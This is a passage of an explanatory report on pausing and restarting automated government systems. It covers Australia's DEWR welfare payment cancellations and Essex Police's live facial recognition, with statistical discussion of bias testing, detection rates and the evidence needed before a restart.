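Five organisations on DEWR's own reference group opposed the restart. In a joint statement published in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they argue that DEWR has not shown how its new processes prevent unfair and unlawful decisions. They also question whether the suspensions that continued throughout the pause were lawful. They want the government to abolish the framework and compensate everyone affected.

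One practical objection is that people who need help with an unfair penalty routinely wait more than three hours on DEWR's phone line. They have five business days to resolve a failure before a suspension, so someone who can't get through can lose a payment over a misunderstanding. DEWR could test this objection by counting how many people tried to call before their payment stopped.

The 2022 act that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as bias, privacy and natural justice in automated employment services. DEWR said the framework was still a draft when the cancellations resumed, though it had finished public consultation on it in September. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that DEWR said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training.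 Those changes may be enough for the two powers that resumed, but it is hard to see why DEWR could not have met a four-year-old legal duty first.

The harm may also extend to far more than 964 people. According to the joint statement, DEWR cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under the rules that resumed in October. Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, estimates from its own analysis that roughly 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. This does not contradict the Ombudsman's figure, which covers only cancellations for persistent failures.

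DEWR's main reply is that many people stop responding because they no longer need the benefit. In its earlier data, a large majority of those who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later. This is a reasonable point about average harm, but if, say, 80% of 80,000 people had found work, 16,000 had not. The Australian Greens' *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026) argues that someone who has been silent for four weeks may well be in hospital or newly homeless. People in such trouble are also less likely to answer questions about their employment three months later, so the data may undercount them.

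The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, objects that the system can again cancel a payment without human oversight, whether or not the person has found a job. If so, a simple safeguard would be for an official to check for recent earnings and try to contact anyone who had none, which would focus staff time on the people most likely to be harmed.

The National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Legal Services says Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up 46% of those whose payments were unlawfully cancelled between 2022 and 2024. That would be about 440 of the 964 people. To find out where the disparity arose, DEWR would need to know what percentage they made up of everyone subject to obligations, everyone reported by a provider and everyone in the penalty zone.

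Providers are a particular concern because the process usually starts with their reports. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's follow-up to the earlier investigation, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), found that DEWR's oversight of providers was ineffective and its remedies for past errors were unfair. DEWR did not begin inviting people to claim compensation until October 2026, the month cancellations resumed.

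The number of complaints will not reliably show whether the restart is working. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that the Antipoverty Centre has published a guide to help people challenge unfair treatment. A rise in complaints could therefore come from more errors or from more people knowing their rights.

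### Essex Police: two tests of the same technology

Live facial recognition scans the faces of people who walk past a police camera. Machine-learning software compares each face with photographs on a watchlist of people the police are looking for and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score reaches a chosen threshold, the software alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person. A false match is a wrong flag, and a watchlist member who walks past without an alert is a missed case.

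Researchers at the University of Cambridge tested Essex Police's system in the field with 188 volunteers. With the threshold at 55, it found 50.7% of the watchlist members who passed the cameras. It identified Black participants significantly more often than others. It also made six false matches, four of them involving Black people.

Those six false matches are too few to settle whether innocent Black people face a greater risk, and how to interpret them depends heavily on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was a third, an unbiased system would produce at least four Black false matches out of six about 10% of the time, compared with about once in 800 tests if it was a tenth.

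The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, measured a much higher detection rate of 89%. The rate was 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The gap between 50.7% and 89% could have several causes. Detection depends on the threshold, the software version, the lighting, the camera angle and the quality of the watchlist photographs. The camera may never get a usable image of a person who looks down or walks behind someone taller. The method of counting can matter just as much. If 100 watchlist members walk past, the camera captures 57 usable faces and the software matches 51 of them, the system has found 51% of the people but 89% of the usable faces. The two tests may have counted the same way, but a detection rate is hard to interpret without its denominator and test conditions.

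Both tests found that the system identified Black people more often, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. The tests could differ in this way even if the true gap were the same, for instance because one had fewer people in the relevant groups.

### Why "not significant" does not mean equal

A significance test asks whether chance could plausibly explain a difference. If the answer is yes, the true difference may be zero, but it may also be large. Suppose NPL had tested 100 Black men and 100 white men and obtained the same rates. The difference would be 8 percentage points, with a standard error of

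√(0.94 × 0.06 / 100 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 100) = 4.2 points

The 95% interval would run from −0.2 to 16.2 percentage points. It includes zero, so the result would not be statistically significant, but the result would also be consistent with the system finding Black men 16 points more often. A test would need about 220 men in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 94% against 86%.

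To show that the rates are close enough, testers have to start by assuming that they aren't. They choose the largest gap they would accept, such as 5 points in either direction, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within those limits. Equivalence tests usually use a 90% interval. If the true rate were 90% for both groups, the test would need about 620 men in each group to have an 80% chance of passing. A gap of 8 points would fail however many people took part.

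The 8-point gap also looks larger when measured by the people the system misses. It missed 14% of white men and 6% of Black men, so a white man on the watchlist was more than twice as likely to go undetected. This can be unjust even though the men it finds really are on the list, because if the police are looking for equal numbers of Black and white men for similar offences, the Black men are more likely to be arrested. The police also decide who goes on the watchlist, and any bias in those decisions would add to the gap.

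### The pause, the restart and the figures from live use

Essex Police paused its use of the technology after the Cambridge findings, took advice on the threshold and restarted in April 2026. Changing the threshold can be sensible because it affects both types of error and can affect groups differently. However, results at one threshold do not apply at another, so if a force moves away from 55, the 50.7% figure no longer applies to its system. The force then needs new detection and false-match rates for each group at the new setting.

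The software's supplier later reported that the system had scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, with no false matches. This is good evidence that false matches have become rare. If every face has the same small chance of a false match, zero errors in 353,000 suggests a true rate below about one in 118,000. The evidence is weaker for a minority group. If 5% of the faces belonged to Black people, the limit for them would be about one in 5,900. The count of zero false matches also depends on officers having checked the identity of everyone who triggered an alert.

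The company's figures cannot show how many watchlist members the system missed, because nobody records a member who walks past without triggering an alert. If the system finds 89% of them, the 173 correct alerts mean that about 194 walked past and it missed about 21. If it finds 50.7%, the same 173 alerts mean that about 341 walked past and it missed about 168.

For the same reason, live figures cannot settle the question of racial bias that led to the pause. Suppose 52 of the 173 alerts were for Black people. If 60 Black people on the watchlist had walked past, the system would have found 87% of them, but if 100 had, it would have found 52%. Police do not routinely collect the demographics of people on watchlists, so outsiders cannot even roughly compare the list with the alerts. Recording ethnicity for each watchlist would help, but it would not show who walked past.

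The police can measure missed matches by repeating the Cambridge method during ordinary deployments. They could add volunteers' photographs to the watchlist, ask the volunteers to walk past at unannounced times and count how many the system finds. With 40 volunteers, the system would find about 36 if it performed as it did for NPL and about 20 if it performed as it did for the Cambridge researchers. Forty volunteers are enough to tell those two results apart, but comparing ethnic groups would require pooling volunteers from many deployments.

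### What a restart should depend on

| | Australia's compliance software | Essex facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Legal advice, after 17 months in which no check found the fault | A field test that found a racial difference |
| Scope of the pause | Individual powers, one at a time; most suspensions continued | Live use of the tool |
| Fallback | People kept their payments | Officers looked for wanted people without the tool |
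| Evidence for the restart | Software corrections, training and internal testing | The NPL test and advice on the threshold |
| What remains unknown | How often the resumed decisions are wrong | How many watchlist members the system misses, and from which groups |

Both bodies had a fairly easy fallback. DEWR could leave payments running, and the police could go back to methods they already used. Pausing is harder when a tool delivers something people need. If the US Department of Veterans Affairs switched off its automated processing of survivor benefits, staff would have to decide those claims, and families might wait longer. Such an agency can pause safely only if it has enough trained staff to take over.

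The scope of a pause should match what the agency knows about the fault. Essex had evidence about the tool as a whole, so it made sense to stop using it live. DEWR first learned of a problem with one power, so pausing only that power was a reasonable start. But the other powers relied on the same software and weak checks, and DEWR took another year to pause the last of them. When an agency finds that nobody has compared a system with the law, it should probably assume that other parts of the system have similar faults until it has checked them.

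Evidence for a restart has to address the reason for the pause. A low number of false matches does not show that detection is equal, and training officials does not prove that they now exercise discretion. A direct test for the Australian cancellations that remain paused would be to give officials closed cases with varied circumstances and check whether they record relevant reasons and sometimes decide against cancellation. If they cancelled in every case, the new human review would probably be a formality.

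The agency should also write down its conditions before it sees the results, with a number where possible. Choosing a limit afterwards makes it too easy to accept whatever the test finds. Essex could have required the gap in detection rates to be within 5 percentage points under an equivalence test. DEWR could have set a maximum error rate for a random sample of test cases and asked someone outside the department to judge whether the system had passed.

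Testing has to continue after the restart, because finding no errors in a sample doesn't rule out harm on this scale. If reviewers checked 300 randomly chosen cancellations and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At the earlier pace of 80,000 cancellations a year, that rate would affect about 800 people a year, nearly as many as lost their payments unlawfully in the 27 months before the first pause. DEWR could reduce the risk by resuming cancellations in one region first and reviewing every case there before extending them to the rest of the country.
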